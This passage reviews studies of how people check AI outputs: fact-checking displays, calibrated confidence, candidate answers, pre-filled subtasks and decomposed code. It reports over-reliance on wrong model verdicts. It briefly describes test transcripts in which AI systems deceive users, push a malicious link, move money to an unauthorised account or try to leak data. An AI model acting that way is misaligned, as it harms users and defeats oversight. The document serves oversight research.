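The model also made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. Even in the best combination, these account for roughly three quarters of the remaining errors, because the model's verdict stood on those sentences whatever raters thought. More careful raters or better displays can't reduce these errors. That would take a model whose confidence better predicts its errors, or a rule that lets people overturn some of the confident verdicts.

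### Evidence without a verdict

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the model was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether any part of its work was still useful to them. They formed ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output:

- One saw the model's search queries and results.
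- One also saw the quotes the model had selected from them, the *evidence*, but no reasoning or verdict.
- Six saw combinations of the reasoning (together with the evidence), the verdict and the confidence score. The fullest display included all of these.
- One saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing for "accurate" and the other for "inaccurate". The researchers call this display a debate.

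All raters could do their own research, and warnings told the assisted groups that the information might be misleading.

| Display | Accuracy on uncertain sentences | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
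| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Showing raters the model's reasoning with its verdict helped them most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score made little difference to this pattern, although a low score was meant to make raters more careful.

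Evidence alone helped less when the model was right, but it did no harm when the model was wrong, probably because quotes can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. In a sample output from the study, the sentence being checked calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C. According to one page in the evidence, adults need 40 mg a day, and according to another, 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. If the model had compared these numbers wrongly, a rater with only the quotes could still have compared them correctly, while a rater who also saw the verdict might have accepted it without checking.

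Jain and colleagues tested evidence under fairly favorable conditions. They sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, and they note that its search results and quotes may have been correct even when the verdict was wrong. Raters might do much worse with outdated or one-sided evidence.

The overall gain from evidence is less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and with that many, one may look significant by chance. A chart in the paper also gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would reduce the gain from six points to four. Evidence was significantly better than the debate and the verdict with a confidence score, but not clearly better than the other displays.

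The best display depends on which sentences are being checked. Compared with evidence alone, showing reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. The two displays would lead to equal accuracy if the model were right about 74% of the time, close to the 70% in Si and colleagues' experiment. The model was right on only 60% of the uncertain sentences, so evidence alone was better for those. When the model was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone, but the model by itself was more accurate than any group of raters.

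The debate display seems to have had almost no effect. Many raters may have ignored it, because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. It was also a single exchange of prepared arguments, so the result is only weak evidence about full debates, in which each side answers the other.

Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from relying too much on the model. Raters in additional groups earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. On the sentences the model got wrong, unaided raters with a bonus did better than those without one (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found less over-reliance with higher pay, but their participants were solving mazes and could check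 the AI's answer by tracing a path on the screen. A rater may have to repeat the search to refute a well-written explanation that includes real quotes, and some may not have seen any reason to.

### Time per sentence

Raters were slower with each of the nine displays than raters who worked unaided. Those who saw only search results took the longest, and showing evidence also added a lot of time. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters with only search results read them carefully, and that those with evidence more often visited the pages the quotes came from.

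Some of the extra time may come from the study's design. Assisted raters had to answer an additional question about how helpful the display was. All raters were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity, so they had little reason to work faster even if the display made that possible. Speed and accuracy might both be different if raters were paid per sentence.

In the formula's terms, evidence raised both *d* and *c*. Whether it is worth using depends on how else the raters could spend the extra time. Among raters with evidence, a majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single rater. If voting improves unaided raters' accuracy by a similar amount, a team might gain more from adding an unaided rater than from giving evidence to its existing raters. The study did not compare these two options for equal amounts of human time.

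The paper also reports the number of ratings per hour in each wave of the study, but these figures don't show whether the model's help changed raters' speed. Raters gave 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave and 14.2 in the wave that compared the displays. The first wave covered all 1,918 sentences, including many easy ones, while the comparison wave covered only the 611 on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower. The 14.2 figure also averages one unaided group with nine assisted ones. In a later wave, raters again covered the whole set but gave only 13.0 ratings an hour. Three of the four groups in that wave had help from the model, and the raters may also have become more careful, so either could explain the slower pace.

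### Practised raters

By that later wave, many raters had done similar tasks before. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences. Without help, these raters were about as accurate as the earlier group had been with evidence. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

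Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target", because a display that helps beginners can hold back people who have learned the task. This is plausible, but the study did not follow the same individuals from wave to wave, and some weaker raters may have left the pool, which would also raise the average.

The improvement also affects the 91.3%, because the raters behind that figure could have taken part in earlier experiments, whereas the unaided raters behind the 89.3% came from the first wave. When practised raters worked under both conditions in the later wave, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Most of the two-point difference may therefore have come from practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, 2026) is a follow-up that extends this work to other tasks.

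### Less effort, but too little weight on the model

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants read statements based on Wikipedia, and the only help they got from GPT-4o was its probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could follow a link to a Google search or use other sources before giving their own probability. The researchers had calibrated GPT-4o's probabilities so that about 80% of the statements shown with a probability of 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with their accuracy, and learned the right answer after every statement.

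In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain it was true than when the model gave a probability of 50%. Some of this difference would probably have occurred without the model, since the statements it is confident about also seem slightly easier for people. A second experiment gives a better estimate of the model's effect, because participants saw its probability for some statements and not for others. Seeing the probability reduced the average time per statement from 48 seconds to 45. The reduction was 7 seconds when the probability was above 75%, but only 1 second when it was between 25% and 75%.

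Yet participants also gave the model too little weight. When a calibrated model's probability is 90%, anyone who agrees with it will be right 90% of the time. When the model's probability was above 69% or below 33%, participants were less accurate than if they had always agreed with it. They were more accurate than the model only when its probability was closer to 50%. At exactly 50%, where agreeing with the model would be right half the time, they were right 62% of the time.

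People gather less information when the model is confident, yet they then fail to follow it. These findings are compatible because gathering information and combining it with the model's number are separate steps. Somebody can see "80% true", do only a quick search, and then let a weak hint from that search outweigh the model.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights that participants gave to each source. The calculation uses odds, where a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. To combine two independent pieces of information correctly, a person can multiply their odds, provided that true and false statements are equally common. Participants behaved roughly as if they had first raised the model's odds to the power of 0.8 and their own to the power of 1.6. Suppose the model says 80% and a quick search suggests a probability of only 30%:

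| | Odds from the model | Odds from the search | Combined odds | Probability true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 4 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Participants' weights | 3.03 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 44% |

A person with the correct weights would answer "true", but a typical participant would answer "false". Most of the difference comes from the second column. The participant gives the model slightly too little weight and their own search far too much.

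The answers in the experiment fit this explanation. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. This overconfidence was especially strong among people who had not used any outside source. The researchers estimate that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the slight distrust of the model would add only 0.1. They contrast this with an earlier study in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own judgement. They hypothesise that professionals may know their own abilities better and be more sceptical of outside advice.

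These results are compatible with the over-reliance found by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, because the studies compare people with different standards. Jain and colleagues compared assisted raters with unaided ones on the items the model got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared participants with somebody who always follows a confident model and so accepts all its confident errors. The same people can fall short of both standards. In Si and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts but also rejected enough right ones to end up less accurate than ChatGPT. A general warning to trust the model less might lead people to accept fewer wrong verdicts but reject more right ones.

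### When the model's number adds nothing

In the second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also let the model alone decide the cases where its confidence was high, as Jain and colleagues had done. The human time in the table is an average over all statements, including those that nobody looked at.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the model's number | 68.9% | 48 |
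| People, with the model's number | 72.3% | 45 |
| Model if confident, otherwise people without its number | 74.7% | 16 |
| Model if confident, otherwise people with its number | 74.9% | 20 |

The model alone was right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide the cases where it was confident cut human time by more than half and improved accuracy. Showing people its number on the remaining cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

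This is partly because the researchers divided the statements so that people saw only those on which the model was unsure, and a probability near 50% gives them almost no information. Quotes from a web page can contain the answer even if the model is unsure what they show. That may be why evidence helped the less practised raters on the Gemini sentences, where the model was also unsure. It doesn't explain why practised raters gained nothing, unless they had become good enough at searching to find the same pages themselves.

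In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. With web search, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. The best policy would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the model alone.

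The researchers made this estimate without a new experiment, by assuming that people would respond to a given probability as they had in 2024. People's trust in such models may have risen or fallen since then. The answer key was also wrong or ambiguous for 12 of the 20 statements they examined on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with it. The model's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and a gain of less than half a point is too small to measure reliably with these labels.

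## Choosing among a model's candidate answers and reviewing its pre-filled subtasks

Fact-checkers often accept a model's wrong verdict when it comes with a fluent explanation. Researchers have tried two kinds of help that leave more of the decision to the person. The model can offer several candidate answers for the person to choose from. Or it can split the question into smaller ones, fill in the ones it can answer with high confidence, and leave the rest to the person.

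### How the two designs work

With candidate answers, the work goes as follows:

1. The model names its two or three likeliest answers and gives a short reason for each.
2. The person reads the question, the candidates and the reasons.
3. The person gives an answer, which need not be one of the candidates.

Suppose the question is who won the US presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. A model might offer two answers, Franklin Roosevelt based on a birth year of 1940 and Harry Truman based on a birth year of 1948. The person only has to look up Pelosi's birth year to see that Roosevelt is right. If both answers were wrong, the person would have two errors to reject.

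With subtasks, the person works on parts of the question:

1. The model splits the question into subtasks, answers each one and rates its own confidence.
2. It fills in the answers it is confident about and asks the person for the others.
3. The person answers those and can change the ones already filled in.
4. The model or the person combines everything into a final answer.

Here the model might prompt the person for Pelosi's year of birth and then find the winner of that year's election itself. This should take the person less time than answering the whole question, provided the model can identify which parts it is bad at.

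### Two candidates when the model is unsure

Xu and colleagues tested both designs in their follow-up to the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including questions about long stories, factual questions, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. The raters were online workers with some experience evaluating AI. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

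The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the model got 98% of them right. On the 952 test items from the other sources, a majority vote of unaided raters was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. Because most people would do best to leave most of these items to the model, the researchers offered help only on the items where the model was least confident, usually the bottom tenth of each source. They used 69 of these 191 items to tune their methods and the other 122 to measure the results.

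On those 122 items, individual raters were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with two candidates. The model alone was right on 37.7%. The gain depended on whether the model's own answer was right:

| | Items | No help | Two candidates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

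The upper row covers only 38% of the items but contributes about two thirds of the overall gain when each row is weighted by its number of items.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. The averages don't show over-reliance in the stricter sense used here, because raters who saw candidates did no worse on the items the model got wrong than raters who didn't. One reason may be that a display with two candidates can include the right answer even when the model's most common answer is wrong. Raters adopted a suggestion on 61% of the items the model got wrong, and 22% of those adopted answers were right. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time, but they probably rejected suggestions more often on questions they knew something about.

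Individual items give better evidence of harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, both candidates were wrong and the assisted majority went along with them, while the unaided majority answered correctly. Eight of these were factual questions that people could look up. Others were tedious tasks, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression, where raters seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. Each item had only a few votes, so chance could explain some of the reversals.

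Suggestions helped most when they were quick to verify. A candidate answer to a question about a long story gave raters something specific to look for in the text, and a nearly correct answer to a factual question was sometimes easy to fix. These results fit two of the initial hypotheses, that a proposed answer gives people a definite claim to test and that a wrong answer may contain reusable parts. The order of the candidates also seems to have mattered. On some puzzles and science questions, raters passed over a right answer listed second, perhaps because they had settled on the first.

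The gain is much smaller when raters vote. A majority vote was right on 43 of the 122 items without help and on 47 with two candidates. Voting raised the accuracy of unaided raters from 28.4% to 35.2%, because different people made different mistakes, but it raised the accuracy of assisted raters by only 0.2 points. People who had read the same two candidates probably made many of the same mistakes, as annotators do when they correct the same parser's output.

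### Subtasks that lost the question

In the subtask condition, GPT-5-mini split each item into an average of about nine subtasks. Humans helped with the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them, and the model later combined the answers. The table shows how many items each method got right, using majority votes for the three human conditions.

| Type of item | Items | No help | Two candidates | Subtasks | Model alone |
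|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Possible deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Subtasks worked best on questions that consist of separate lookups. In factual questions, the model flagged almost half of the subtasks for human help, and people could search for each missing fact. The combined answers were right on 11 of the 20 questions, more than people or the model got right alone. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the division of labour works.

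On long stories, the improvement came instead from the model finding the relevant passages and combining its own answers. The model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so the result is weak evidence of what they contributed. With their help, it answered 10 of the 16 questions correctly, the same number as when it worked alone.

Every answer on possible deception was wrong. Raters were supposed to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor chats about gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent moves money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them confidently and left none to people. None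 of the subtasks for either transcript addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

The model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about the conversation, so the subtask answers could all be correct and still be useless together. Raters who read the whole transcript did much better, getting 9 of the 17 items right unaided and 13 with two candidate answers. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. A simpler safeguard would be to ask the person the original question again at the end. The risk is probably smaller for computer programs, which already consist of parts that people can test separately.

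The approach failed on the science questions for another reason. Many required people to consider several technical constraints at once, and most raters lacked the knowledge to do so. On some questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, no request for help was triggered, and the final answer was still wrong.

Overall, subtasks lowered the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 26.3%. Xu and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance in this condition, which they suggest is because raters did not see the model's answers. But they describe an interface that did show raters those answers. The model also wrote the final answer, so that answer's accuracy doesn't measure human judgement alone.

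### Accuracy on model errors and the ceiling

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a formal definition of the measure that the earlier sections have called accuracy on model errors. Let *A* be 1 if the model's answer to an item is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *H* be the same for the human answer. Then

*q*₀ = Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 0)

*q*₁ = Pr(*H* = 1 | *A* = 1)

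Here *q*₀ is accuracy on model errors, and *q*₁ is its counterpart for the items the model got right. If the model is right with probability *p*, overall human accuracy is

*pq*₁ + (1 − *p*)*q*₀

Researchers can also measure *q*₀ for unaided people by working out afterwards which items the model got wrong. If *q*₀ is lower with help than without it, that is a sign of over-reliance. When there are more than two possible answers, *q*₀ can be lower than the detection rate *d*, because a person may reject one wrong answer and choose another.

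The same measure determines how much anyone can gain by combining human and model answers. Imagine a perfect chooser who takes the right answer whenever the human or the model has it. This chooser's accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*₀

which is the ceiling for any method that picks one of the two answers. Human accuracy on the items the model gets right, *q*₁, doesn't appear in it, because the chooser can take the model's answer there. People raise the ceiling only by being right where the model is wrong.

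In Xu and colleagues' full test set, the model was wrong on 296 of the 952 items, and unaided people were right on 85 of those. So *q*₀ was 29%, and the ceiling was 77.8%, which is 8.9 points above the model alone. If human and model errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on about half of the 296 items, as they were on all items. But people and models tend to get the same questions wrong, which lowers the ceiling.

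### More accurate overall, worse on the model's errors

Shi and colleagues applied these measures in a larger experiment with 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a command, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters, three for each item in each of three conditions: no help, candidate answers, and pre-filled subtasks. The human answer was the one most of the three raters gave.

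Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate answers, and raters did not see how it had ranked them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subtasks. Unlike in the earlier study, the subtasks could continue over several rounds, and the raters combined them into a final answer themselves.

| Condition | Model for comparison | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
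| No help | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76.2% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.5% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| No help | Gemini | 62.5% | 77.7% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Pre-filled subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 89.2% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

(The accuracy when the model was right, and most of the ceilings, follow from the other figures and the models' own accuracy. The two rows without help describe the same human answers, compared with different models.)

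With candidates, overall accuracy hardly moved. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and there the candidates raised accuracy by 7.3 points. On the other 34.7%, accuracy fell by 16.1 points. The net change is

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

If the two changes stayed the same, candidate answers would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 69% of the time. This threshold is close to the 70% and 74% at which explanations overtook plain evidence in the fact-checking experiments.

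Subtasks raised overall accuracy by two points, with a gain of 11.5 points where Gemini was right and a loss of 14.4 where it was wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the answers are used. If the raters' answer is final, the two-point gain is worth having. If it will be combined with the model's answer, the raters have become less useful, because they now mostly repeat what the model already had right, and the highest accuracy the combined answers could reach has fallen by five points.

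The pattern holds without voting. For individual raters, weighting every dataset equally, accuracy on model errors fell by 12.6 points with candidates and by 10.8 with subtasks. Both drops are much too large to be chance variation among the items.

### Raters who followed the model into an error

One item from the experiment shows how this happens with candidate answers. A user asks an AI assistant which of several statements about eating disorders fits the user's demographic group. The assistant picks "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is a man. When asked about the user's gender, it says it has no information. Raters had to decide whether this message was deceptive. The dataset's answer is yes, because the assistant denies an assumption it has just relied on.

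All three unaided raters said yes, after 22 to 50 seconds. The raters in the candidate condition saw two options. Sonnet's preferred option was that the message was truthful, because the assistant really didn't know the user's gender. The other was that the earlier reply had implied the user was male. Although the right answer and the reason for it were on the screen, two of these three raters chose the wrong one. The two assisted raters with usable times took 9 and 28 seconds, so they don't seem to have spent longer weighing the options.

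Subtasks could make people slower and still lead them to the wrong answer. In another item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art, and raters had to say which of two replies the user preferred. Unaided raters all chose the right reply in 27 to 80 seconds. Raters with subtasks all chose the wrong one and took 57 to 347 seconds. Gemini had filled in that this reply was more empathetic. It had also included the original question among the subtasks and answered that this reply was better overall, so raters saw its verdict after all. Checking the subtasks may have felt like careful deliberation, but most of them repeated the same preference.

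Raters got a third item wrong even though Gemini's own conclusion was correct. They had to identify a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other people. The display showed Gemini's steps but not its conclusion. Each rater started from a different filled-in name and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the raters had seen the correct name in the first round. Hiding the conclusion prevents people from copying it, but they can still build on a wrong step.

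Shi and colleagues also compared the change in median completion time with the change in accuracy for each dataset and kind of help. Raters sometimes took much longer with help, but their accuracy did not reliably rise when they did. The time per item, *c*, can therefore rise while *d* falls, which is the opposite of what scalable oversight needs.

### Two faults that distorted the results

Shi and colleagues found two errors in their data that had changed the apparent effect of the help. They describe both because other researchers could easily make the same mistakes.

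One problem was that questions had more unaided votes than assisted ones. The researchers had collected some ratings before they built their rating platform, and because these had no label for the condition, the software counted them as unaided. Each question in the factual set therefore had an average of 7.26 unaided answers but only about 3.15 assisted ones. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, even if the individuals are no better. Unaided individuals were right 71% of the time on these questions. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three people would be right about 80% of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 89%. The extra votes made unaided people look better and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The researchers removed the older ratings.

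The other fault worked in the opposite direction. For questions about different cultures, raters had to mark four statements as true or false. The program that read their answers accepted only one format, such as "1: TRUE", and silently dropped answers such as "1. TRUE". The displays with help constrained what raters could type, while raters without help typed freely. As a result, the program discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers but only 0.08% of those given with subtasks. These discarded answers accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset. A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings and restored three votes per item in every condition.

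Both faults affected one condition more than another, so collecting more data in the same way would not have removed them. The corrected results are more credible, but other researchers can't fully check them because the human ratings are not public.

### What else could explain the difference

The conditions ran as separate studies on the recruitment site Prolific, and the available records don't show that people were randomly assigned to them. Nobody worked in two conditions on the same dataset, so differences between the people could look like effects of the help. This matters most where there were few raters. For the household robot's commands, 11 people gave all the unaided answers, while 21 people worked with candidate answers and 43 with pre-filled subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could make the help look worse than it was.

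The experiment also can't show which kind of help is better, because Sonnet wrote the candidates and Gemini wrote the subtasks. Swapping the models might have changed the ranking.

Neither assistant could search the web while preparing its help. This seems to have greatly reduced accuracy on factual questions, from 80.4% without help to 53.3% with candidates and 76.7% with subtasks. Tested on their own, Sonnet answered 81.2% of these questions correctly and Gemini 89.2%, presumably because they could search then. Raters may therefore have seen a wrong candidate on questions that were counted as ones Sonnet got right. Without the factual questions, candidates would have raised overall accuracy on the test items by about 0.8 points instead of lowering it by 1.3.

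However, the lack of search can't explain most of the fall in accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Sonnet made more than 1,000 errors, only about 45 of them on the test set's 240 factual questions. Even if unaided people had got all 45 right and assisted people none, that would account for only about 4 of the 16 points.

Some of the answer keys are also open to doubt. The users who chose the preferred replies knew the earlier conversation, but the raters did not see it. In one transcript of a possibly dishonest agent, raters followed the model's verdict of "suspicious", and the answer key counted this as an error even though the agent had tried to leak data. The key seems to have recorded whether the attempt succeeded, not whether the behaviour was suspicious. In such cases, accepting the model's correct answer counts as over-reliance.

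### Finding the items where people are right

A perfect chooser would gain 8.9 points, but a real one has to decide whether to trust the person or the model without knowing the answer. Xu and colleagues used the model's confidence to decide and gained 0.4 points. Their method sent people only 9 of the 85 items that people got right and the model got wrong. The model's confidence averaged 65% on those 85 items and 52% on items that both got wrong, so low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for both.

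In the newer experiment, unaided people were about as accurate as the models, so the possible gain was larger. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answer and the unaided raters' answer on each test item would have given 79.1% accuracy. The confidence-based methods reached at most 68.0%, one percentage point more than Sonnet alone.

People were better than Sonnet at refusing unsafe commands to the household robot, but these methods failed to use that strength. Excluding tasks with many steps, people correctly refused 48 unsafe commands that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On 39 unsafe commands that people correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a method that measures confidence by agreement among attempts kept Sonnet's answer.

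Shi and colleagues found that choosing between people and the model by type of question was on average no better than leaving everything to GPT-5.4-mini. In the earlier transcripts, people had been good at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation toward somebody's email address, while GPT-5-mini had been better at spotting suspicious links and code. They turned such observations into written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them to the new items. Rules that describe human strengths on one set of tasks may not carry over to others.

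Choosing between the human's answer and the model's also doesn't undo the harm from the model's help. When the model was right, the method usually chose its answer anyway, so better human answers added little. The harm remained when the model was wrong, because the correct human answers were missing. In one comparison, showing raters candidate answers still lowered accuracy after this choice by 7.2 points on the questions the model got wrong. The loss with subtasks was 1.7 points, which could be chance. Raters with subtasks were also more confident, so the method chose their answers more often, including the wrong ones.

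Shi and colleagues propose either showing people evidence without a verdict or asking them for their own answer before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues had found that showing evidence without a verdict did no harm when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues want both ideas tested on items where the model is confidently wrong, because a rule that sends people only the items the model is uncertain about may leave those out.

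## Repairing and reviewing code with decompositions and critiques

Splitting a task into parts worked badly in Xu's experiment when the model divided up the wrong question. With code, the checker can run tests on the whole program and each of its parts as well as read them, but the tests only cover the inputs somebody thought of.

Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a list of daily temperatures and returns the length of the longest run of days above 20 degrees. It writes this in Python:

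```python
def longest_warm_run(temps):
    best = 0
    run = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > 20:
            run = run + 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 0
    return best
```

The function counts warm days in `run`. On a cold day, it saves `run` in `best` if it is the highest count so far, then resets `run` to zero. For the temperatures 25, 10, 22, 23 and 10, it correctly returns 2. Without the final 10, it returns 1 instead of 2, because it never compares the last run with `best`. Someone who only tested lists that end on a cold day would accept the function.

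A **decomposition** splits the program into smaller functions that together do the same thing, errors included:

```python
def is_warm(t):
    return t > 20

def run_lengths(temps):
    lengths = []
    run = 0
    for t in temps:
        if is_warm(t):
            run = run + 1
        else:
            lengths.append(run)
            run = 0
    return lengths

def longest_warm_run(temps):
    return max(run_lengths(temps), default=0)
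```

Now the checker can test each part. For 25, 10, 22 and 23, `run_lengths` should return 1 and 2 but returns only 1, so the error must be in that function. The person still has to find it, but has less code to search.

A critique is a written list of claimed flaws. For the original function, a model might write these comments:

- If the list ends on a warm day, the function ignores the last run.
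- The function crashes if the list is empty.
- The name `t` is not descriptive.

The comment about the last run is correct and leads almost directly to the repair, returning `max(best, run)` at the end. The comment about empty lists is a false alarm because the function returns 0 for them, but the checker has to reread the code or run it to find out. The comment about the name is correct but probably too minor to spend time on.

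### Repairing competition programs

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether decompositions help people repair programs. The researchers recruited 30 programmers, mostly college students. The 11 experts could solve hard problems on the practice site LeetCode, and six had won medals at national or international olympiads in informatics. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but hardly any hard ones. GPT-4 wrote the programs, and the researchers randomly chose 30 problems from those where its program failed at least one test, so every program in the main experiment was wrong.

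The researchers measured how much a decomposition is worth to the person making the repair. They call this its *assistive value*:

*η* = ∫₀ᵀ *e*(*t*) d*t*

Here *e*(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after the person has worked on it for *t* minutes, and *T* is the total time. The value is the area under the curve of *e*, so it is higher when the program improves sooner. Suppose *T* is 30 minutes and a program passes 40% of its tests at the start:

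| Course of the repair | Assistive value |
|---|---|
| Passes all tests after 20 minutes | 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18 |
| Passes all tests after 10 minutes | 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24 |
| Passes 90% after 5 minutes and never improves again | 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 24.5 |

The last repair gets the highest value even though the program is still wrong. Wen and colleagues also counted how many programs passed every test, which matters because a program that fails a tenth of its tests may be useless.

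To find out what makes a decomposition useful, they had people repair several decompositions of the same program and then explain what had helped or hindered them. From these records they picked five pairs in which one decomposition had clearly been more useful than the other and the comments explained why. They included these pairs as examples in GPT-4's instructions and used it in three roles. The critique model predicted what people would find unhelpful about a new decomposition, the refine model rewrote the decomposition accordingly, and the rank model chose the most promising version.

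These critiques are about how the program is divided, not its errors. The researchers rejected any decomposed program whose outputs differed from the original's, because GPT-4 might have fixed or broken something while dividing up the code.

| Programs that passed every test after the repair | Original program | Decomposed program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

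Non-experts also worked 3.3 times as fast, and experts 2.4 times as fast. The figure for non-experts is based on the time they took to reach an average of 68% of tests passed, which fell from 40 minutes to 12. The time they took to complete a repair may have fallen by more or less than that.

Non-experts with decompositions did about as well as experts without them, a result that researchers in scalable oversight hope for. Expertise still mattered, since the gap between experts and non-experts was 26.7 percentage points whether both groups had decompositions or neither did.

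Decompositions made little difference to problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes and a large difference to those that took over 40. This makes sense because people gain less from dividing a program they can already follow. But sorting problems by repair time may exaggerate the contrast. Some problems will have taken long partly because of bad luck, and people would probably have repaired those faster on a second attempt even without help.

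How the program is divided also matters. In one comparison, turning every condition and loop into its own function produced the most functions and the simplest, but did not help people much. The useful decompositions followed the logic of the problem. In a puzzle about opening and closing doors, for example, a function for toggling a single door made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, although the doors affect one another.

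When people chose between two decompositions without doing the repair, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the five pairs. A developer who asks people which kind of help they prefer may therefore choose the less useful one.

### A wrong program compared with a blank page

Wen and colleagues also compared repairing programs with writing them from scratch, using 18 problems that GPT-4 had failed. People who repaired GPT-4's programs got better results in less time than people who wrote their own. In the earlier formula, *c* + *f* was smaller than *s* even though the model's answer was wrong, presumably because much of the code was reusable.

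Non-experts took an average of 24.8 minutes to write correct programs from scratch for ten problems that GPT-4 had also solved. Running GPT-4's program against a good set of tests would have saved nearly all of that time.

However, over-reliance was almost impossible because the programmers knew that their job was to debug, and the system told them when a program had passed all the hidden tests. The experiment is good evidence about *f*, the time a repair takes, but not about *d*, the share of errors that people catch when they don't know whether there is one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test decompositions on subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The time limit is also unclear, because the instructions mention 30 minutes but some of the reported repairs took more than an hour.

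### Programs that are quicker to read

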